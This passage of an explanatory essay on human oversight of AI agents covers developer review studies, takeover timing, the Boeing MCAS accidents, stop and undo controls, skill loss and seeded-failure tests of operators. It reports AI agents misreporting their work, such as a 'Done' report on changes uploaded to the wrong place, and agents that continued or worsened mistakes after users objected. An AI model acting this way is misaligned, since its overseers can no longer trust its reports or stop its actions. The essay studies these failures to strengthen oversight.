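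The team also recorded eye movements, heart rate and breathing, but none of these reliably showed whether someone would catch a defect. Time without typing was a better sign, probably because people stop typing to read and think. Software that treats keystrokes and clicks as evidence of attention could therefore record reading and thinking as inattention.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible fault, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A single success may have restored their trust, which would fit the research on complacency. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and some defects were much harder than others. Overall, participants caught 39% of silent defects before a visible failure and 40% after one. The result justifies a larger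 study but is too weak to show how quickly alertness fades.

The tasks were also short and low-stakes, which one participant gave as the reason for putting in less effort. Professional developers have more reason to check, but they also have far more code to check.

### How developers review an agent's work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* shows what such developers do in their own jobs. Its researchers, who worked at Microsoft, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and identified four forms of oversight work:

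- *A priori control* means limiting the agent before giving it a task, for instance with a list of things it must never delete.
- *Co-planning* means working out the approach with the agent and dividing a large task into small ones.
- *Real-time monitoring* means following the agent while it works. It was rare, perhaps because many tasks took the agent only a minute or less.
- *Post hoc review* means checking and correcting the result. Developers talked about this most.

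People using coding agents found the code hard to review because they had not written it. One compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. When they asked the agent to fix a fault, they had to review all the code again because the agent might have changed other parts. Some read every line of code for an important system, while others let the agent work freely on a prototype.

Most relied on shortcuts. The experiments give some idea of when each one fails.

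Some developers treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done. The participants who accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable made a similar inference. Both groups overlooked that an agent's actions can differ from its plan.

They also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, though several developers recognised that this is only as reliable as the tests themselves. Every silent defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had passed the automatic check.

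Another shortcut was to skim the code, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes for anything odd. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it is much less likely to reveal that a ticket price was estimated or that a "less than or equal to" should be "less than".

Developers tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know. One said, "I shipped a feature in Go. I did not know Go a month ago." He had reviewed every line, and the code looked legitimate to him. In a small study by Dissanayake and colleagues, six beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, but the beginners were not correspondingly less confident. People may therefore trust an agent most where they are least able to catch its mistakes.

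The researchers see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can inspect everything an agent produces. They are reasonable for a prototype, where a fault does little harm, but the interviews can't measure how many faults get past them in more serious work. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company, and most had generous resources, so other workplaces may differ.

### From code to a live interface

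A developer who doubts the billing program can run it on a copy of the data, change one number and run it again without affecting customers. A user can't safely check whether the agent chooses the right month by having it book the same house again, because she might end up with two bookings. The site may also have changed its prices, or the agent may choose differently the second time. Targeted tests helped with 26 of the 28 silent defects that participants fixed, but no such test exists for many actions in a live interface.

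She can usually still look at the underlying interface, which often has its own record of the result, such as the contents of a cart, the status of a return or the booking page in her account. This record is better evidence than the trace because the agent did not write it. Checking it would have revealed both the missing item in the pizza order and the return that the shop never received.

She still has to check the right details. If she opens the booking and checks only the price, she won't know whether the month is correct. Before the agent starts, she could write down her requirements, such as "May, refundable, no insurance", and later compare each one with the site's confirmation. This would apply the idea of the Specification without relying on ticks that come from the agent's trace. The routine is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

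A user can test some of the work an agent does in a live system. If the agent sets up a rule that files invoices in a separate email folder, the user can send herself an invoice and see where it goes. She can do this because the rule keeps running, unlike a payment, which happens once.

The difference between code and live actions also matters in programming. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose code passed 225 tests, and which then uploaded its changes and reported "Done". It had uploaded them to the wrong place, so the request for changes that it was supposed to update was not updated. The tests missed this because they covered only what the code did.

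For some questions, the trace may be the only evidence left. If a site showed "free cancellation" when the agent booked and later changes the page, the user needs a screenshot taken at the time of booking. Magentic-UI sometimes took screenshots before a page had loaded, and the researchers had to replace them by hand for their displays. An agent that works through scripts may leave no screenshot of the step.

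The studies of Magentic-UI provide little evidence about such cases. Most of their tasks were questions that participants could research again. Of the tasks the researchers set in the first study, only the pizza order changed anything on a website, and it stopped at the cart. People may well do worse when they can't redo the work to check it.

The consequences of finding an error late also differ. A developer who finds the refund fault before releasing the program loses a few minutes. A user who finds that her booking is for the wrong month can cancel free of charge before the deadline, but after it she has to pay for a house she won't use.

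## Stopping the layer and taking over

An operator who spots the wrong month while the agent is still working can prevent the booking, if she is quick enough. A *takeover* means that the operator stops the layer and continues the task through the underlying interface. She has to:

1. notice that something is wrong,
2. understand what it is,
3. stop the layer,
4. learn the current state of the task,
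5. act through the underlying interface.

If t₁ to t₅ are the times these steps take, the takeover succeeds only if

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅ < T

where T is the time from the layer's mistake to the harm. In some tasks the first three steps are enough, because stopping is itself safe, as it is with a half-completed booking form. A car drifting towards a barrier keeps moving after the driver switches the automation off, and she needs all five steps before it gets there.

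### Nine seconds to stop a form

Suppose an agent ticks the wrong option on a form and submits it 9 seconds later. The operator glances at the screen every 15 seconds while doing other work, and needs 5 seconds to understand the mistake and stop the agent. She can prevent the submission only if she looks within 4 seconds of the wrong choice. If mistakes fall at random between her glances, the chance that she looks in time is 4/15, or about 27%.

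In general, if she glances every G seconds and needs r seconds to understand and stop,

share of errors stopped in time = (T − r) / G

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. Each of the three times can be improved:

| Situation | Time to submission (T) | Time between glances (G) | Time to understand and stop (r) | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 9 s | 15 s | 5 s | 27% |
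| She understands and stops faster | 9 s | 15 s | 3 s | 40% |
| She glances more often | 9 s | 8 s | 5 s | 50% |
| The agent waits 6 seconds before submitting | 15 s | 15 s | 5 s | 67% |

The short wait helps most here and requires no action from the operator. An approval gate is stricter, since the agent can't submit the form until she answers.

These figures are optimistic because they assume she recognises the mistake whenever she looks. If she recognises only half of the mistakes she sees, the 27% falls to about 13%.

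### How long people take

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in driving. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to intervene after a warning or the start of a critical event, but averages in individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. Drivers were slower when holding a phone or tablet, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

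A designer has to allow more than the average of 2.7 seconds, because many drivers take longer. In most of these experiments, an alert also prompted the driver to take over, so she didn't have to notice the problem herself. An agent that picks the wrong month gives no such alert. Timing also usually ended when the driver first moved the wheel or pedals, which she can do before she understands the traffic around her.

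Surprise makes the later steps harder. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator experiment by Kinney and O'Hare in which 22 pilots dealt with an engine failure. None crashed when they expected the failure, but when it came without warning, 45.5% crashed or tried to land on water and the rest landed safely. Their heart rates also rose more in the unexpected failure, and they scanned their instruments less. The percentages are rough with so few pilots, but the technical problem was the same in both conditions, so expecting it probably made much of the difference.

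The review distinguishes *startle*, a reflex triggered by something sudden and intense, from *surprise*, which arises when events don't match what a person expected. After a startling noise, people's simple movements recover within about 1 to 3 seconds, but their ability to process information can suffer for 30 to 60 seconds. A pilot may therefore grab the controls promptly and still be unable to work out what is wrong. In another experiment the review covers, 18 pilots heard a fire bell and a loud bang during an approach in bad weather. About a third of them performed worse afterward, for instance by starting the climb away from the runway late.

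A computer-use agent can surprise its user, though it rarely startles her. Surprise lasts longer the further events are from what she expected, because she has to revise her whole understanding of the situation. For example, a user who thinks the agent is comparing prices and then sees a payment receipt has to work backwards through several steps before she knows what to stop.

### How MCAS worked

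In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots countered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic function that then acted again. MCAS, which Boeing had added to the aircraft, was conventional software, not AI. It operated while pilots were flying by hand, and the aircraft followed the combined effect of the pilot's control movements and those made by MCAS.

The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and tended to push the nose up at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. MCAS countered this by moving the *stabilizer*, the adjustable horizontal part of the tail, to bring the nose down. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains that Boeing wanted the MAX to handle enough like its predecessor that pilots could switch without simulator training.

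MCAS became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. As the aircraft left the runway near Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. The two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a similar fault led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157 people.

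The pilots had several controls that affected MCAS, and each left something undone:

| Pilot's action | Effect | What it left |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the control column | Raised the nose with the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail | MCAS kept moving the stabilizer |
| Press the trim switches on the control wheel | Stopped or reversed the stabilizer | MCAS could act again 5 seconds later |
| Set the cutout switches | Cut power to the stabilizer's motor, which stopped MCAS | The stabilizer stayed where it was, and the trim switches no longer worked |
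| Turn the trim wheel by hand | Moved the stabilizer through cables | The crew had to do the motor's work themselves |
| Extend the flaps | Made MCAS inactive | MCAS could return when the flaps went up |

The behavior in the first row could mislead experienced pilots. On a 737, pulling the column normally interrupts any electric command that moves the stabilizer nose-down. Boeing disabled this while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues point out that the same pull would stop a faulty autopilot from lowering the nose but would not stop MCAS. A pilot who couldn't tell which of the two was moving the stabilizer couldn't predict whether pulling would stop it. Barshi and colleagues class this as a mode problem and argue that a formal model like Rushby's could have exposed it during design.

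### Why it acted again

Pressing the trim switches reset MCAS. If the measured angle was still too high 5 seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS gave another nose-down command. Its designers assumed that pilots would use the switches to return the stabilizer all the way to neutral, so that each activation would start from the same place.

Early in development, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees, out of about 4.2 available in the nose-down direction. Suppose a pilot reverses only 1.5 degrees of each full activation, leaving 1 degree in place. The second activation then starts 1 degree too far nose-down, and the third starts 2 degrees too far. The third would take the stabilizer to 4.5 degrees, beyond its limit, even though the pilot responded every time.

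KNKT lists three ways out of this cycle. The crew could trim long enough to remove the whole error, use the cutout switches, or stop pressing the trim switches altogether, since pressing them reset MCAS. The last is hard to discover in the air because each press appears to help.

The Lion Air captain kept the aircraft under control through more than 20 activations by trimming against them. He then handed the controls to the first officer without mentioning the repeated trimming. The first officer trimmed too little, and the force needed to pull the column reached 103 pounds. Regulations allow a maximum of 75 for a short effort with both hands. The aircraft was flying properly at the handover, but the first officer lacked knowledge of its state, which is the fourth step of a takeover. He didn't know that something was pushing the nose down every few seconds.

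### The response that Boeing assumed

Boeing's safety assessment followed guidance from the US aviation authority, the FAA, in assuming that a crew would respond to an unwanted MCAS command within 3 seconds. The US House Transportation Committee (2020) gives the figure as 4 seconds. The two figures may be compatible, since some guidance that KNKT cites allows 1 second to recognise a failure and 3 more to react. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the assumed 4-second response was one reason Boeing rated the failure "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That rating allowed the design to rely on a single sensor.

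The assumption was roughly right about the pilots' first movement and badly wrong about the rest:

| Response | Time |
|---|---|
| Assumed response | 3–4 s |
| Lion Air captain pulls the column, first activation | Under 2 s |
| Same captain uses the trim switches, first activation | About 10 s |
| Same captain uses the trim switches, second activation | 8 s |
| Crew of the previous flight sets the cutout switches | 3 min 40 s |
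| Crew of the accident flight sets the cutout switches | Never |

MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.81 degrees in 3 seconds, about a third of its maximum, and could reach that maximum in 10 seconds.

Boeing had a warning from its early simulator trials. The House Transportation Committee found that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to a simulated MCAS failure, and that the pilot called the result "catastrophic". Aviation Week reports that Boeing did not tell the FAA about these trials.

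The simulator tests behind the rating also made the problem easier to recognise than it was in flight. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing moved the stabilizer directly, without simulating the faulty sensor. The test pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn, but they did not have the shaking column or the speed and altitude warnings that the same fault produced on the real flights. The Lion Air crew spent their time on the speed warning and never reached the checklist for a runaway stabilizer.

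That checklist was hard to connect with what the crew saw, because it describes a stabilizer that keeps moving, whereas MCAS moved it, stopped and started again. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement, and the crew had not practised the checklist again when they moved to the MAX. The aircraft also had no working alert for disagreement between the two sensors, because a software error had tied the alert to an optional display that Lion Air had not bought.

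The aircraft had the same fault the evening before, with a different crew and a third pilot in the cockpit. After 12 activations, the captain decided the stabilizer was running away and set the cutout switches. He later switched the power back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut it off again. The crew trimmed by hand and landed in Jakarta. They were able to take over, but it took them minutes. The captain's written report mentioned neither the shaking column nor the cutout switches, and the next crew took off without knowing about them.

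The Ethiopian crew set the cutout switches much sooner. The airline's pilots had received information about MCAS after the first crash. Setting the switches was the correct way to stop MCAS, but it also turned off the motor the pilots needed to undo the nose-down trim MCAS had applied. They had to keep pulling back on the control column, and they reported that trimming by hand did not work. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that someone had turned the power back on. MCAS acted again 5 seconds later.

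Both accidents had several causes, including reliance on a single sensor and, in Indonesia, faulty maintenance. They can't show how often pilots fail to take over, but they do show that the time a person takes to make a first movement is a poor measure of the time they need to find the correct one.

### What a stop button leaves behind

The stop button on a computer-use agent is like the cutout switch, in that it prevents new commands and leaves the effects of earlier ones in place. Several things can remain:

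- *Sent messages.* If the agent has written to the owner of a holiday house to accept an offer, the owner may act on it. The user has to send a second message, and the first may already bind her.
- *Background jobs.* An agent may start a script that sends 200 invitations. If the user stops the agent after 50, the script may go on to send the other 150, because it runs as a separate program.
- *Half-finished forms.* The agent may have ticked a non-refundable rate on page one before the user stops it on page three. If she completes the form by hand, she submits the agent's choice as her own.

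The third case is easy to overlook because people tend to think of the work as theirs after a takeover. She would have to go back to page one to find the tick.

Chen and colleagues note that relevant state in software can be hidden, delayed or out of date, even when an agent has screenshots, page structure and tool responses. The person who takes over from the agent has the same problem, so she has to check several parts of the underlying interface, such as the sent mail folder, the list of running programs and the bookings page.

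### Pause, stop, undo and manual control

Products use these words for different things, so it helps to separate what happens to the agent from what happens to its work.

| Control | What happens to the agent | What happens to earlier actions | Typical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Waits and keeps its plan | They stand | The page may change or time out before it resumes |
| Stop | Ends the run | They stand | Separate programs may continue |
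| Undo | Depends on the product | Some of them are reversed | Outside effects remain |
| Manual control | Waits while the user operates the interface | They stand until the user changes them | The agent may not know what she changed |

A pause suits a user who wants to correct one detail. Some software, such as Osprey, saves the state of the run, but that state includes only the information the agent had when it paused. If someone else takes the house during an hour's pause, the agent has to read the page again before it continues.

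A stop control works best when it can stop the job as well as the agent. Lightfall's buttons act directly on the scan, so a scientist can end a bad measurement without going through the agent. An ordinary website has no such button, and closing the browser may stop the agent but leave an order in progress on the shop's computers.

Undo is the most valuable of the four and the least complete. Anthropic added a rewind function to its coding agent, Claude Code, in September 2025. It could restore files the agent had changed with its editing tools, but not files changed by commands the agent ran in a terminal, so rewinding a session that used both could leave a mixture of old and new files. Chen and colleagues note more generally that two sets of actions may look equally powerful but differ greatly in how fully anyone can undo them.

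Where undo works, it lengthens T in the takeover condition. If a booking has free cancellation for 24 hours, the user has a day to notice that it is for the wrong month, and it hardly matters whether she glances at the screen every 15 seconds or every 15 minutes. For many office tasks, making actions reversible will therefore help more than training people to react faster.

Manual control matters when only the user can or should do the next step. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, let users take over its browser to enter passwords or card numbers, and took no screenshots while they did. This protects the user's data, but the agent then has to infer what she did from the resulting page. If she also corrected the month, the agent may still be following a plan that contains the old one.

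The MCAS accidents suggest checking, before resuming any layer, whether the cause of an error is gone or only its effect. Trimming corrected the stabilizer's position but not the false sensor reading, so the error came back. Similarly, if an agent has misread "first week of May" as a week in June and the user changes the date on the form without also correcting the agent's interpretation of the request, the agent may search for June again at the next site.

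### Whether using agents erodes the skill to oversee them

A person can take over a task only if she still knows how to do it. Bainbridge argued that automation wears down its supervisor's skills. Mitchell and colleagues make a new version of this argument, concluding that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Agents are flexible by design, so nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance, and people have to judge some sequences while the agent is working. To do this, they need knowledge of the task, a critical attitude and awareness of what the agent is doing. People maintain these abilities by looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and solving problems themselves, which are the activities they hand to the agent. A beginner who starts with an agent may never develop these abilities.

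Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they do not report a case of it happening. Developers may train agents on users' approvals. Tired users approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim, so training may favour such plans and make careful review even less likely.

The evidence cited for lasting loss of skill comes from other people's studies, and much of it concerns something else. Some of it is self-reported. One study found weaker connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model, but connectivity doesn't measure how many errors someone catches. Fatigue at the end of a long session is also a problem, but it may go away after a night's sleep.

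More direct evidence comes from outside the supervision of agents. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The result is worrying because the doctors were experienced. However, the study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could account for part of the drop.

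The evidence from pilots is more mixed. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising failed instruments. Steps 2 and 4 of a takeover depend on these three skills.

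*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers new to a software library learned it with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The result supports the claim that people learn less when AI does part of the work, but the quiz was on the same day, so it doesn't show how the groups would compare after a year.

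These studies suggest that people are likely to lose skill at a task they stop doing, and that this is more likely for diagnosis than for routine movements. None of them followed people who supervised agents for months to measure whether they caught fewer errors. The slogan about oversight also conflates delegating a task with supervising it. People lose practice because they delegate the task, but supervising it may teach them something if they find out how well they did. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed more silent defects after seeing their earlier results.

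Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it works. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. The difference in the task makes experience with search engines weak evidence that people will adapt to agents, but it doesn't show that they can't. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but an explanation helps only a reader who knows enough to judge it, and no display can restore lost skills.

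### Practice as a remedy

Mitchell and colleagues' most direct remedy is for people to do the underlying task regularly without AI. Organisations can rotate staff between assisted and unassisted versions of the same work, which also limits fatigue, or let users decide whether to see the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues also propose that users write down their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, which takes less time than doing the whole task and still exercises the judgement. Finally, they suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and using missed ones as a reason for a break or retraining.

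Doing some tasks by hand to stay in practice takes extra time. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand and 3 minutes to supervise. Supervising 20 of them takes an hour, and doing one of the 20 by hand raises the total to 87 minutes (19 · 3 + 30), or 45% more. A hospital or an accelerator may accept that, but few people will book every twentieth holiday by hand. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, and they report no trial showing how much unaided work is enough.

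Taking over a task partway through is also different from doing it from the beginning. Someone who fills in a form by hand every week gets no practice at finding a wrong tick on page one, or a script that is still running, after stopping an agent on page three. Drivers who had already been through one takeover were faster at the next, so it makes sense to rehearse takeovers, starting from work the layer has left half done.

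The rehearsal should include the other conditions that would accompany the failure. Boeing's test pilots dealt with a moving stabilizer in a quiet cockpit, but the Lion Air crew had to deal with it while the control column shook and the instruments disagreed. A realistic drill for an agent would probably involve a fluent message that all is well, no alarm, and a user who is busy with something else when the mistake occurs.

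## Testing whether operators are in command

A realistic drill can also test whether the operator is in command. Someone puts deliberate errors, called *seeded failures*, into the layer's work and records whether the operator finds them in time. If she regularly misses them, she is not in command, regardless of her job title or whether the stop button works.

### A test the operator can fail

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a test in which a system's overseers monitor it for a set time. Researchers record whether the overseers detect its errors, intervene when necessary and correctly override bad decisions. This is more demanding than a demonstration in which an expert stops the agent on cue, which proves little because the expert knows when to press the button.

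The test should use the people who will do the job, while they also do their usual other work. In the 1993 complacency experiment, participants who had nothing else to do detected failures very well. Operators who have experience with AI agents should also be tested, because in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants with more of this experience fixed no more silent defects than the others.

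Test runs should also be as long as runs in practice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. An hour-long unattended run would be a poor test of how people supervise those systems.

During the test, the layer should work correctly for long stretches, so that the operator has a chance to relax, and it should fail in several ways. For example, the agent might enter the wrong month in plain view, report a booking it never made, or leave a script running after the operator presses stop. Some of the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were far easier to find than others, so the result of a test with only one kind of failure can depend heavily on which kind the tester chooses.

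The tester also needs to know how well the operator and the AI layer each perform alone. Suppose a travel clerk working alone gets 4 bookings in 100 wrong and an AI agent working alone gets 10 wrong. If they get 10 wrong together, her supervision adds nothing. If they get 6 wrong, she catches some of the agent's errors, but the office would make fewer errors without the agent. Together they do better than either would alone only if they get fewer than 4 wrong.

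Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies of three systems in which people and agents together did better than agents alone. This shows that the people contributed something, but not that they would have done worse without the agents.

The layer's own accuracy doesn't measure how much supervision it needs either. In a comparison that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points without help. To reach 76% reliability, one needed humans to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

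### What to measure

Suppose the clerk supervises 500 bookings over several weeks, and 20 of them contain a seeded failure. She stops 12 of the 20 before payment, notices three more after payment and misses five. She also interrupts 24 of the 480 correct bookings. The 12 failures she stopped would have cost $50 each, and the other eight $400 each.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
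| Failures noticed | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| Failures stopped in time | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Needless interventions | 24 of 480 | 5% |
| Harm prevented | $600 of $3,800 | 16% |

She stopped most of the failures but prevented little of the harm, because she caught the cheap ones.

The test has to count needless interventions because someone who stops every booking catches every failure. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates how well a person tells failures from correct runs and how readily she steps in. It measures the first as

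d′ = z(share of failures noticed) − z(share of correct runs interrupted)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. For the clerk, d′ = 0.67 − (−1.64), or about 2.3. A colleague who notices 90% of the failures but interrupts 40% of the correct bookings gets 1.28 − (−0.25), or about 1.5. He catches more failures only because he interrupts so much more often.

For each failure, the tester also compares how long the operator took to react with how long she had. Her average reaction time can mislead, since five seconds is fast enough when a payment goes through after nine seconds but too slow when it goes through after three. Failures she never noticed have no reaction time, so leaving them out makes her look faster than she is.

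To measure situation awareness, the tester can pause a run without warning and ask the operator which month the agent has entered and what it will do next. The tester can compare the answers with what the site shows and what the agent does next. These questions also remind the operator to pay attention, so it is better to ask them in sessions separate from the main test.

Testing confidence requires a similar comparison, between how sure a clerk is of the correct bookings and how sure she is of those that contain a failure. Since 480 of the 500 bookings are correct, a clerk who says she is 96% sure of every one is right on average, but her confidence doesn't help anyone find the 20 failures. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were hardly less confident when they had missed a defect.

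### Approvals, clicks and gaze

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish *perceived oversight*, how carefully people think they checked, from *behavioural oversight*, the checking an observer can see, and *effective oversight*, finding and fixing the fault. Software can easily log approvals and clicks, but these are evidence of behavioural oversight at best. An operator who approves 200 requests unread leaves the same record as one who reads all 200 and finds nothing wrong.

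A log full of operator activity doesn't show that the operator is in command either. Before their experiment, the team interviewed 12 people who regularly used AI. One said that even a long exchange with an agent could be mindless if the user mostly replied "yes" or "no" or asked it to fix whatever had failed.

The link between a slower gaze and success in the eye-tracking results may mostly reflect differences between people. On tasks where participants fixed the silent defect, their eyes settled on a new point about 147 times a minute, compared with 167 times on tasks where they missed it. But among the 16 participants who fixed one defect and missed another, the pattern reversed, with their eyes settling about seven more times per minute on the task they got right. Software that treated a slow gaze as good oversight could therefore favour certain people instead of recognising when anyone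 was being careful.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* criticises controlled studies in this field for relying mostly on artificial tasks and indirect measures of this kind. Such measures can still help explain a failure. If the clerk never opened the page with the cancellation terms, she can't have checked them there, though opening it wouldn't prove that she read them.

### How many failures a test needs

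A perfect score on a short test is weaker evidence than it seems. If an operator misses a share p of failures, her chance of catching n independent ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on her miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Seeded failures, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
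| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

An operator who catches all 20 failures in a test might still miss about one in seven overall. To show a miss rate below 5%, she has to catch 59 in a row. If the tester plans to allow one miss, the test needs 93 failures.

Even a good operator is likely to fail such a test. Someone who misses only 2% of failures has about a 70% chance of missing at least one of the 59 (1 − 0.98⁵⁹ ≈ 0.70).

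A small test can show that an operator is *not* in command, but showing that she is takes far more evidence. If she missed only 5% of failures, she would miss three or more out of ten just 1.2% of the time. Three misses in a test of ten are therefore strong evidence that her true rate is higher than 5%.

These figures cover only the kinds of failure in the test. Catching 59 wrong months says nothing about whether she would notice unwanted insurance.

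### Many trials with few people

The calculation also assumes that each failure is a separate piece of evidence. Twenty failures shown to one clerk are not, because a careful clerk will tend to catch most of them and a careless one will tend to miss most. To allow for this, statisticians estimate an effective number of trials:

effective number = total trials / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here m is the number of failures each person sees, and ρ measures how similar one person's results are across those failures. If ρ = 0, her result on one failure doesn't help predict her result on the next, and if ρ = 1, she catches either all the failures she sees or none of them.

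If ρ is 0.2 and ten operators see 20 failures each, the 200 trials are equivalent to only 200/(1 + 19 · 0.2), or about 42, independent trials, fewer than the 59 needed. If 100 operators see two failures each, the 200 trials are equivalent to about 167 independent trials.

Dissanayake and colleagues had this difficulty when they tested whether a visible failure makes people more alert. They compared silent defects that came right after a visible failure with silent defects that came a task later. When they treated every task as independent, the probability of a difference as large as theirs was 2.3% if there was no real effect. It rose to 4.6% when they accounted for the same people doing several tasks.

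An employer who wants to assess one operator needs to run many trials with her. But the operator may learn to expect the failures, and her results are weak evidence of how her colleagues would perform.

### What laboratory tests leave out

Most laboratory sessions last an hour or two, too short to reveal how an operator's attention declines after the AI has worked well for months. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use also weakens the abilities an overseer needs, a loss that a test with new users can't detect.

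Failures are also usually far too common in the laboratory. Four of the six tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study contained a failure. If an agent in ordinary use fails once in 200 runs, a test with 59 failures at that rate takes 11,800 runs. One operator supervising 20 runs a day would need 590 working days. Thirty operators could finish in about 20 working days and would each see about two failures, which also reduces the problem of repeated trials.

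Testing without real stakes could bias a result in either direction. Participants may check less than they would with their own money, because they lose nothing if the booking is wrong. They may also check more, because a researcher is watching them and they have no real deadline. Several people in the interviews said they checked less when they were in a hurry.

Participants also know that they are in a study. Tang and colleagues reduced this problem by not telling people that the study was about manipulation, but anyone asked to watch an agent for an hour can guess that it may do something wrong. The dispute over the control-room study showed that it also matters whether participants are professionals.

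### Incident reports, audits and unannounced tests

Reports from ordinary use include failures that a researcher might not think of. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents. In 60 of them, the failure was visible, but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop the action. Some agents acted faster than anyone could react, and others took an important step without pausing for approval.

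In another 42 incidents, someone recognised the problem and tried to stop the agent, override it or hand the task to a person, but failed to restore human control. In 25 of them, the agent continued with its mistake or made it worse after the user objected. A laboratory study would miss this if its stop button always worked, so some of the seeded failures should affect the controls.

These numbers don't show how often operators fail. The 60 cases are 8.6% of the incidents in the collection, not 8.6% of all runs. People have little reason to report a mistake they stopped in time, and they can't report one they never discovered.

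An audit can find some undiscovered mistakes. An independent checker takes a random sample of work that operators have accepted and compares it with the records in the underlying interface. This is slow if errors are rare. If one accepted booking in 200 is wrong, checking 1,000 bookings at five minutes per booking takes about 83 hours and finds about five errors.

An unannounced test places a seeded failure in the operator's normal work. At airports, for example, software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and afterwards notifies the baggage screener that it was a test. This method tests operators under their normal workload, including the long stretches in which nothing happens.

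On a live booking site, the software would have to block the payment if the clerk missed the error, or the test would cause the harm it is meant to measure. Each test also takes up working time, and staff may see it as a trap. If their employer tells them about the tests, they may watch more closely than usual and may mistake a real failure for a test. Where software can't safely block a missed error, as with an aircraft in flight, a simulator is the only reasonable place to seed one.

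### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but does not prescribe any of these tests. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider, which develops the system, must build in oversight measures or identify measures for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. These measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

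As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls *automation bias*
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

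Systems that identify people remotely from biometric data generally need two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

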